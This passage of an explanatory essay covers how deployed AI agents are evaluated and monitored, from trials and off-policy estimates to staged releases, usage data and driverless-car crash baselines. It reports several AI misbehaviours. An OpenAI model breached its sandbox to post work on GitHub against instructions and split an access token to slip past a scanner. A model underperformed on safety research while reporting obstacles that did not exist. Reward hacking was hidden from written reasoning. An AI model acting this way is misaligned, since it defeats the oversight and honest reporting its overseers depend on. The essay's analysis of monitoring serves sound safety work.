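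That figure counts every visitor assigned to Javo, including those who never opened the chat. This is the right approach because people who open a chat are more likely to buy anyway, so comparing only them with ordinary visitors would credit the agent with purchases it did not cause. The comparison with human sales staff is less reliable because it covers only visitors who engaged, and the visitors who engage with a person may differ from those who engage with a machine. The outcome was also meant to subtract refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after the trial ended on 30 September, but the paper appeared in October, before that period was over. Until someone without a stake in the result repeats the trial, it is better treated as a promising claim by a seller.

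### When the two groups affect each other

A randomised comparison assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other, but agents often break this assumption. At Alibaba, chats the agent never touched got slightly better ratings, apparently because workers with less to do gave them more attention. Alibaba randomised workers, so this benefit stayed in the treatment group, where Wang and colleagues could measure it. If it had randomised individual chats, the same workers would have served both groups, and the human-handled chats would have improved too, making the agent look worse.

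Shared markets can cause a larger error. Suppose a hotel has ten free rooms and would fill them all anyway. In a trial, half the visitors get a booking agent that helps them book early, so they take seven rooms and the other half take three. The agent appears to more than double bookings, but the hotel still sells ten rooms. Of Tannenbaum's 100 sites, 22 are hotels or holiday rentals, and some of their measured gain could be bookings shifted from visitors without the agent.

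The shop's inbox has a similar problem. When the agent gets stuck, it forwards the complaint to the clerks who also serve the control group. This gives the clerks more work, and harder work, so the control group waits longer. That delay is part of the reason the agent appears to outperform the clerks.

One remedy is to randomise larger units that share little, such as separate warehouses or countries. Another is to alternate over time, choosing at random whether the agent or the clerks handle all complaints in each period. The two then never compete for the same rooms or fill the same inbox on the same day. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists several such designs, including the stepped wedge. In its usual form, groups switch to the new system one after another in random order until all of them use it. This design suits a company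 that has already decided on a full release.

Alternating also has drawbacks. A customer who got a generous refund from the agent on Monday may write again on Tuesday, when the clerks are on duty, so effects carry over from one period to the next. Longer periods reduce this carryover but leave fewer periods to compare. Four weeks of daily switching yield only 28 units to compare, even if thousands of complaints arrive, because complaints made on the same day are affected by the same deliveries and website faults.

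### Estimating a trial from old logs

A trial exposes real customers to the new agent. Off-policy evaluation avoids this by trying to predict the new agent's results from the old agent's logs alone. A "policy" is the rule that gives an agent's probability of taking each action in each situation. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) defines the goal as estimating the new policy's expected result without running it in the real environment.

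The classic method, importance sampling, weights each logged action by its probability under the new agent divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old agent answers complaints about broken kettles with a refund 20% of the time and a replacement 80% of the time, while the new one would give refunds 60% of the time and replacements 40%. Refunds satisfy 90% of customers and replacements 70%. Each logged refund gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each replacement 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted average satisfaction rate is 0.2 × 3 × 90% + 0.8 × 0.5 × 70% = 82%. This is exactly what the new agent would achieve, and the shop can calculate it without letting the new agent handle any complaints.

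The method works only if the old agent sometimes took the actions the new one would take. If the old agent never sent replacements, for example, weighting its records cannot make up for the missing cases. A shop can prepare in advance by having its agent choose at random in a few low-cost cases where either choice is acceptable, and recording the probability of each choice.

The method becomes unreliable for long episodes because an episode's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. Suppose the old agent chooses evenly between two actions at every step, and the new one chooses the first with a probability of 75%. The ratios are then 1.5 for the first action and 0.5 for the second. Over 20 steps, an episode with ten actions of each kind gets a weight of 0.056, while one in which the old agent chose the first action every time, a one-in-a-million event, gets a weight of about 3,300.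 A few rare episodes with large weights therefore dominate the average. The mean squared weight is 1.25²⁰, or about 87, so 1,000 logged episodes carry roughly as much information as 11 or 12 live runs of the new agent. At 100 steps, 1,000 episodes provide almost no information. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this exponential growth in the data needed the "curse of horizon".

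A language model's steps are smaller than tool calls. The model writes in tokens, or word fragments, and the weight of a whole text is the product of one ratio per token (*Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, 2026). A single email of 200 tokens may already be too long to reweight reliably.

Researchers can avoid multiplying ratios across steps in several ways, each with a drawback. Weighting each step separately keeps the numbers small, but *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) shows that this corrects only the actions. The situations being weighted still come from the old agent's logs, and the error grows as the two agents diverge over an episode. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) instead uses the ratio between how often each agent reaches a given situation and takes a given action there. These estimates become imprecise where the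 new agent often does what the old one rarely did, which is where a shop most wants a forecast. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models* drops the ratios and learns a simulator from the logs, so the uncertainty lies in how accurate the simulator is. Weighting old logs is sound and takes little effort for choosing between a refund and a replacement, but it can't substitute for a cautious release when an agent works for hours.

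### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

In a staged release, the developer widens access only as evidence comes in, and narrows it again when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a release that OpenAI scaled back before expanding. The model could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI gave it to a limited group of its own staff under monitoring.

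The model did things that pre-release tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a barrier in their sandbox, but this one kept trying. In one case, it was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, while the public benchmark it was working on took submissions on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its work on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked it because a command contained an access token. The model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces when the program ran, so that the scanner would not detect it.

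OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that follows entire sessions and can pause them. It then restored limited access. The pause kept the model within a small group while the company repaired the safeguards, but it couldn't undo the publication. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cite it.

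The evidence for restoring access is weaker than the story suggests. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It concedes in a footnote that a replayed run may not repeat the same action, because of randomness and because the reconstructed environment is imperfect. If the model misbehaves in only 8 of 20 replays and the monitor catches 7, the monitor's success rate is 7 in 8, because the other 12 replays provide no evidence that it detects misbehaviour. OpenAI does not report these counts. The replayed cases had also prompted the new safeguards, so they are an easier test than failures nobody has seen yet.

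OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill if it had not timed out before running. Its outcome was of low severity, but the next such command may not time out. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed, but does not say how many hours the model worked in that time.

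### Utah loosens review in steps

Utah's acne pilot sets its conditions in advance, whereas OpenAI decided when to pause and resume as events unfolded. Since 5 October 2026, an agent from Nolla Health has been scoring patients' acne from photographs and choosing a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, each prescription is reviewed before it goes out. For the next 400, the agent sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and that a severe adverse event at any time returns the pilot to full review.

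The pilot advances only if the agent meets performance thresholds, however long it has been running. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), physicians must agree with at least 95% of the agent's prescriptions, and the agent must not miss any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules a patient out.

With 100 patients and one prescription for each, five disagreements are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true disagreement rate as high as about 10%. An agent with a true agreement rate of 92% would still have about an 18% chance of passing. The count of hard stops is weaker evidence, because it depends only on the patients who should be stopped. If there are ten such patients among the first 100, an agent that catches all ten could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%, at the same confidence level. With 50 such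 patients among the first 500, that upper bound falls to about 6%.

This seems acceptable for acne creams, since the usual side effects are redness and peeling, and reviewers can still contact a patient a week later. In *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the Utah news outlet KSL quotes Nolla's medical adviser as saying that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The last stage is more worrying statistically, because a 10% sample has only a 10% chance of including any particular bad prescription. 22 bad prescriptions must go out before the chance of catching at least one reaches 90%.

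The Utah Department of Commerce has set stricter thresholds for Legion Health, another company whose agent renews prescriptions. It requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The department has also changed its rule for Doctronic, which originally needed 250 renewals in total to move to the second phase and now needs 250 for each group of medications. This is an improvement, because 240 easy renewals of one drug are little evidence of how well the agent handles another.

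Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician still reviewed every renewal. That addresses the concern for the first phase but not for the later ones. The pilots also lack a randomised control group, so agreement rates can show that the agent's decisions match a physician's, but not that patients do better. After about three months, the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that no one had reported a serious safety incident and that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet.

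### Tests that allow continuous checking

An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for checking a staged release every day, as evaluators will want to do, because each extra look raises the chance of a false alarm. That chance is 5% with one look and about 19% with ten evenly spaced looks, and it keeps rising with more. Fin avoids this by fixing the sample size beforehand and waiting until it is reached. Waiting is fine when comparing two wordings of a greeting, but a shop whose agent may be giving money away will want to know sooner.

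A sequential test lets the shop check the results after every action. Suppose the shop would accept a failure rate of 1% and wants to stop the agent if the rate is 5%. It starts with a score of 1. A failure is five times as likely at the 5% rate as at the 1% rate, so the shop multiplies the score by 5 after each failure. A success is slightly less likely at the 5% rate, so it multiplies the score by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, after each success. It stops the agent if the score reaches 20.

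The shop stops if two of the first seven actions fail, because 5 × 5 × 0.96⁵ is just over 20. If the second failure comes later, the shop carries on, but stops if three of the first 47 actions fail or four of the first 87 do.

If the true failure rate is 1%, the score is a fair bet, because its expected multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1. A gambler who starts with one dollar, can't go into debt and plays only fair games has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the shop checks after every action for years. This holds even when the actions aren't independent, as long as the chance that the next action fails is never more than 1%, whatever has happened so far.

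The shop can use the same method to decide when to widen access. It multiplies its score by 0.99/0.95 for each success and by 0.2 for each failure, and treats a score of 20 as evidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Reaching 20 takes 73 successes in a row, compared with 59 for an evaluator who checks the results only once, so being able to check at any time requires 14 more actions. Each failure cancels out about 39 successes.

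A sequential test can still stop an agent only after some failures have been recorded. If the agent's failure rate is 5%, the test stops it after 73 to 112 actions on average, by which time it has failed about four or five times. This is tolerable for 60-dollar refunds, but not for a failure that would ruin the shop. The test is also delayed by the time it takes to discover failures, so if wrong refunds come to light after two weeks, the score is always two weeks out of date.

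### Limits set in advance

When nobody can stop an agent in time, the operator has to limit the damage it can do before it starts. The operator can limit how much the agent may spend, how many copies may run, what they may do, and for how long.

The possible loss is the product of the caps, so if one cap is missing, the others don't limit the total. If each refund is capped at 100 dollars and each of four copies can make 50 refunds a day, the agent could give away 20,000 dollars a day, or 280,000 dollars if the shop takes 14 days to notice wrong refunds. If the software starts new copies whenever the queue is long, the loss has no limit. A simpler cap is to pay refunds from an account that holds 10,000 dollars and doesn't refill automatically.

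This limit holds even if every refund is wrong, so it doesn't require an estimate of the agent's failure rate. It is only as reliable as the conventional program or bank that enforces it. Telling the agent to spend no more than $10,000 is much weaker, as OpenAI's staff learned from a model that looked for ways around its sandbox.

A cap on amounts does not limit every harm. One email containing the whole customer list is as bad as a hundred, so the agent should have no access to the list. Utah's pilots limit permissions in this way, with published lists of drugs and a ban on controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test a product the greater the possible harm and the harder that harm is to undo.

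When a deployment has a time limit, someone must act to continue it rather than to stop it. Utah's agreements run for at most 12 months, and an extension requires a fresh decision. The shop could give its agent a password for the payment service that expires every evening, so that the agent loses access unless someone renews it.

Caps on refunds also limit what the shop can learn about the agent. A month of refunds below 100 dollars is little evidence of how the agent would handle a claim for 3,000 dollars, which a dishonest customer has far more reason to invent. When the shop raises the cap, it should start a new record for the larger refunds.

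## Usage data from large deployments

A shop's records cover only one agent doing one job. The company that supplies the model receives requests from thousands of customers' agents, so it can measure which jobs people give to agents, how closely people supervise them, and how often agents take actions that can't be undone. Trials are poorly suited to these questions because experimenters, rather than customers, decide what the agent may do.

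### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which other firms' software uses its models. It also draws on whole sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The API covers far more kinds of work, but Anthropic has no reliable way to link one request to the next, so it had to study each call separately. Claude Code sessions show work from start to finish, but nearly all of them involve programming.

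Claude labelled each API call, using the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point. According to these labels, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve actions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

The 0.8% is low, but it is an average for single tool calls, and an agent may need dozens of calls to finish a task. If each call in a 50-call task had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, a third of such tasks would include at least one irreversible action. The share of irreversible actions also differs widely between jobs. Nearly half of the sampled calls come from software engineering, where agents edit files repeatedly, and Anthropic notes that sampling individual calls overrepresents such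 long workflows. The refund agent needs only four calls to settle the kettle complaint, and one of them sends an email that it can't take back, so at least 25% of those calls are irreversible, about thirty times the average.

People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that this is because approving every step becomes impractical in a long task, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. It can't check the second explanation because it doesn't know how experienced the API's users are.

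Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk, and Anthropic averaged the scores within clusters of similar calls. The average was 6.0 for planting hidden code to steal access keys, 4.8 for moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory, and 2.2 for trading cryptocurrency autonomously. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent thefts are security tests, and it cannot tell whether the trades were real. The trading score may be fair if most of these agents are trading with pretend money, but it would be much too low if they were investing people's savings.

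Anthropic sees equally little of what happens after a call leaves its servers. If the shop's payment program holds large refunds for a clerk to approve, Anthropic sees only the agent's request, which may look unsupervised. To protect privacy, the analysis also drops any cluster with too few customers, so a dangerous use that only one or two companies have thought of would not appear in the published results. All the data come from one provider, whose customers may differ from those of its competitors.

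### How people supervise a coding agent

In Claude Code, a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic focused more on the longest 0.1% of turns, whose minimum length rose from about 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. That is plausible, but the mix of users was also changing. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and one of Anthropic's explanations is that the number of users had doubled.

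Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks people shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The data fit that account, but people who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may attempt harder tasks.

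Only some interruptions are attempts to prevent a mistake. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These findings are useful evidence that halting works in ordinary use, though Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Programmers also have tests that reveal many mistakes before release, which a clerk watching forty refund conversations does not have.

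A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, which include the choice of commands. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. So even a user who firmly controls the goal usually lets the agent choose the commands, including any that might delete something. The study excludes sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity and probably get the least supervision.

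### Errors in automated labels

These figures depend on a model's labels, and even a small error rate can distort the count of something rare. Suppose 0.8% of actions are irreversible, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million actions, it flags 7,200 of the 8,000 irreversible ones and wrongly flags 9,920 of the other 992,000. The measured rate is therefore 1.7%, more than twice the true one, and only 42% of the flags are correct.

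The same arithmetic can be used to calculate the true rate of irreversible actions from the reported rate r. If the classifier catches a share s of the irreversible actions and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the true rate is (r − f)/(s − f). The table applies this formula to a reported rate of 0.8%, with invented error rates.

| Irreversible actions it catches | Other actions it wrongly flags | True rate if it reports 0.8% |
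|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 0.89% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.34% |
| 50% | None | 1.6% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 1% | Impossible, since it would report at least 1% |

A larger sample would not remove the differences in the table. With a million independent calls, chance alone would move a rate of 0.8% by only about 0.02 percentage points in either direction, far less than those differences.

Checking labels by hand helps, but finding missed cases requires reading many calls. If an evaluator reads 300 unflagged calls and none is irreversible, up to 1% of all unflagged calls could still be irreversible at 95% confidence, which is more than the entire reported rate. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires reading about 3,000 calls, again with none irreversible. Anthropic validated its labels against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevent its staff from reading the customers' calls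 behind the published figures.

Its checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no person involved, but sometimes labelled a call as involving a person when none was. The 73% is therefore an upper bound. If Claude made this mistake in 30% of the calls with nobody involved, the true figure would be 61%. The difference between simple and complex tasks would grow from 20 points to 29, because complex tasks have more unsupervised calls and the same error rate would hide more of them. But if Claude made the mistake in 60% of unsupervised calls on simple tasks and never on complex ones, the difference would disappear. So the comparison depends on whether the error rate is similar for both kinds of task.

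The follow-up study compared some of the classifier's labels with automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. A shop can check labels against its payment records in the same way.

### Public traces of agents

Outsiders who can't sample Anthropic's API can still study what agents and their developers leave in public. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from AISI and the University of Oxford, examined 177,436 agent tools from public packages that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. A model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that reason about it, and those that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The last group's share of "usage" rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

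"Usage" here means downloads. A download shows that someone installed a package, but not that an agent called its tools. Someone who installs a calendar package that can both read and write may only use it to read. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 packages to download records, and says the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the same two percentages as the share of "action" tools that agents use, although the underlying data count downloads.

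By number, only 36% of the tools change anything. The rise comes largely from popular general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. This matters for evaluation because a tool that can click any button can take irreversible actions its maker never listed. But the 65% can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.8%, since most changes, such as edits to a file with a backup, are easy to undo.

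Fourteen experts each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts. Six experts agreed with it 72% of the time on whether a tool is general-purpose. These error rates are too high for counting events as rare as irreversible actions. However, they would not by themselves produce a rise from 27% to 65% unless they changed a lot over the period.

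Code contributions are another public trace. Stein searched the history of each package for signs of a coding agent, such as a line naming it as co-author, a configuration file or a contribution from a known bot account. The share of new packages with such signs rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses agents that leave no label. Some of the rise could also come from agents labelling their work more often. Unlike with private usage data, anybody can check whether a project's maintainers accepted a change or later reversed it, but public code provides no evidence about refunds and emails, which leave no public trace.

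### Looking for unknown failures

A classifier can count only the kinds of failure that someone has already defined. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for others. One of its models searches real ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood is getting worse, assesses whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and groups similar cases. OpenAI uses only conversations from people whose settings allow it.

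One user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete single cells or entire rows. ChatGPT assumed rows and provided neither a warning nor a backup, and the user reported losing all the data. Reviewing the code beforehand would not have revealed the mistake, because the code was correct under one interpretation of the request. In another case, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours.

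Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models, so they are a good place to look, but most violations may still be elsewhere. If one conversation in ten got worse and these were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would include only 18% of the conversations with violations. The method also works only if the user is the one who suffers. A customer who gets an undeserved refund is delighted, and the recipient of an agent's unwanted email isn't in the conversation. Sheahan calls the search's discovery of a likely gift-card scam a "fortunate catch" because the distress in the user's own begging messages drew attention to it.

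More capable models made better judges when tested against human experts' labels, but the test contained a higher proportion of bad behaviour than real traffic does. A judge that is usually right when half the cases are bad may flag mostly harmless cases when only one in a thousand is bad. The same problem applies to identifying irreversible actions.

An agent that works alone may have no user whose mood could get worse. OpenAI monitors the agents that its own researchers use, but these monitors can miss things that people notice. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's account of one such failure. Researchers saw the model abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. The monitors did not flag this as misaligned behaviour. OpenAI then built a test in which matched coding tasks were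 presented either as safety research or as work to make models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the hidden requirements on the safety tasks and 16% on the others. A monitor that reads one session can detect only that the agent struggled, and the comparison is needed to show that the agent can do better. OpenAI's researchers have no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and one of them suggests that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly.

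### Written reasoning as evidence

Most models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor may find a plan to break a rule before anything has happened. Google has separate monitors for reasoning and for actions, and a team that responds to their alerts. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google considers monitoring the reasoning one of its most effective techniques. The written reasoning is useful only as long as the model has no incentive to leave things out.

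Training can create such a reason, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed an existing training run in which the model's written reasoning could affect its reward, and looked for reward hacking (getting a high score through an unintended shortcut). If training discourages reasoning that mentions shortcuts, a model can adapt by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

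The model in Google's run seems to have taken more shortcuts while writing about them less. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, and open ones fell from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted only admitted hacks would have shown a 10% improvement while the behaviour got worse, and one that searched for suspicious words would have shown a much larger improvement.

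This run was small and produced no released model. But in a comparable run at Google where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

How much this weakens a monitor depends on how common hacking is. Suppose one solution in ten is a hack, and a monitor finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning behind a particular solution. The chance that the solution is a hack then falls from 10% to 1.2%, based on the share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning at the start of the run, but only to 3.9% based on the share at the end. Clean reasoning is still some evidence against a hack, but it is much weaker than an admission is as evidence for one.

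Such pressure doesn't always have a visible effect. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and found no clear loss in how well monitors could use it, though it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Both companies now try to avoid such grading. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that this may not be enough. If breaking a rule gains a reward of g, and a monitor catches it with probability q and imposes a penalty of c, training favours breaking the rule whenever g is greater than q × c. Reasoning that makes the violation seem acceptable then leads to more reward, even if nobody grades the reasoning itself. This is an argument about incentives, and experiments are needed to show how strongly the effect appears in a given model.

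Models may also write down less of their reasoning. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones could increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps. The researchers do not treat this as proof of deception, and part of the cause is a wish to cut computing costs. Either way, a monitor that reads this text can't find a plan the model didn't write down.

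Reading an agent's reasoning can even make a monitor worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes a simulation by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained why or said how many records there were. Persuasive justifications could be the reason, especially when both models are from the same family. In other experiments, reasoning revealed problems that monitors had missed when they saw only the actions. It is therefore sensible to have one monitor judge the actions before another reads the reasoning, and to investigate if either raises an alarm.

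### Access and cost

When an agent handles a refund, the evidence is spread across several companies. The model's developer has the request and the reasoning, the shop has the order and the customer's reply, and the payment service has the record of whether the money moved. Srikumar and Nguyen observe that these companies don't share their data, and propose a common format for recording which model an agent used, which tools it called and what data it read. They want privacy rules built into the format because a log detailed enough for an investigator also contains a lot of information about customers.

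Outsiders can read the labelling instructions Anthropic gave Claude, but they can't relabel the calls or see which clusters the privacy rules removed. Even a government tester may have limited access. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's own models to process full reasoning, and that AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. An auditor could measure a provider's labelling errors without seeing private data by submitting its own tool calls, some irreversible and some not, and asking for the labels. The provider would have to agree, and the auditor's calls would have to resemble real ones.

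Real-time monitoring also uses computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for forbidden output once added 23% to the cost of running a model, and that Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by checking all traffic quickly and reserving intensive analysis for what looks risky. If the intensive check runs on one response in 25, it adds 0.9% to the cost instead of 23%. However, it never sees anything that the quick check misses.

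The classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces 17,120 alerts per million calls, which people then have to review. At one minute each, review takes 285 hours, more than half of it spent on false alarms. Reviewers who mostly see harmless cases may also start approving flagged actions out of habit.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring agents according to the harm they could do, and recording only a sample of routine activity. Sampling works for common mistakes, but a company that keeps one record in a thousand will almost certainly have no record of the one call that deleted a database. The company can easily avoid this because it knows which of its tools send emails and move money. Its own software can fully record every call to those tools, so no classifier has to guess which actions are irreversible.

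## Driverless cars: a fleet's record set against human drivers

Driverless cars have the longest public record of any AI system that acts in the world. A car can't undo a turn, and stopping it in traffic may be as dangerous as letting it drive on. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs the largest American robotaxi fleet, which drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo calculates that its robotaxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

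That percentage compares 183 recorded crashes with the roughly 1,024 crashes Waymo estimates average human drivers would have had. The result therefore depends heavily on how Waymo made that estimate.

### Building the human baseline

American operators must report their driverless cars' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and for years they had to report even the slightest contact. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, no vehicle's speed changed by even one mile per hour. People rarely report such minor collisions to the police, so comparing all recorded crashes would make the driverless cars look much worse than human drivers. Waymo instead compares crashes that injured somebody or set off an airbag, which are less likely to go unreported.

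The human figures exclude freeways and come from police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Within each county, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense city streets have more crashes per mile than suburbs.

A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two drivers, while a robotaxi fleet usually contributes only one of the cars. The fair comparison is therefore crashed vehicles per mile. Nationally, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022 but only 1.9 crashes, so using the crash rate would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

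The last step corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the police count covers only 68% of the total. Dividing that count by 0.68 raises it by 47%. Waymo applies this correction to injury crashes only.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
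| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals follow from Waymo's crash counts if the human crash rate is known exactly, which it isn't. They cover only chance variation in the fleet's count, such as 183 crashes instead of 200. More driving won't correct an error in the human crash rate.

Waymo's baseline for human drivers can be tested against one from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS calculated human injury-crash rates for the same four cities from police records, without correcting for unreported crashes. The table compares these rates with Waymo's baseline, first as published and then without its correction for unreported crashes.

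| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's baseline | Without the correction | IIHS's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

Waymo's and IIHS's figures are very close in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's is more than three times as high, probably because IIHS used the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo weights the streets its cars use. Waymo's choice seems better in principle, but it strongly affects the overall result because San Francisco supplies more than half of the 1,024 expected crashes. With IIHS's San Francisco rate, the overall reduction falls from 82% to 71% if the usual correction for unreported crashes is applied, and to 57% if it is not. The size of the advantage is therefore much less certain than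 the table of results suggests, though it is hard to find assumptions that eliminate it.

### Checks by outsiders

For their own comparison of crash rates, IIHS researchers read the operators' descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% lower than human drivers' (95% interval 60–75%). Their rate was lower in three of the four cities and 3% higher in Austin, but the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

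The operators wrote those descriptions, which is a weakness. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read similar reports from all operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model, which may be easier to sway than a human reader, reached that conclusion in only seven. Jang therefore relied on the points of contact, and still found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit.

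Insurance claims avoid the problem in another way, because the person who wants compensation decides whether to file one. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 insurance paper, summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with people driving recent models with modern safety features, which is a good answer to the objection that Waymo's new cars are being compared with old ones. The study answers complaints about company authorship less well, because the insurer Swiss Re did it together with Waymo.

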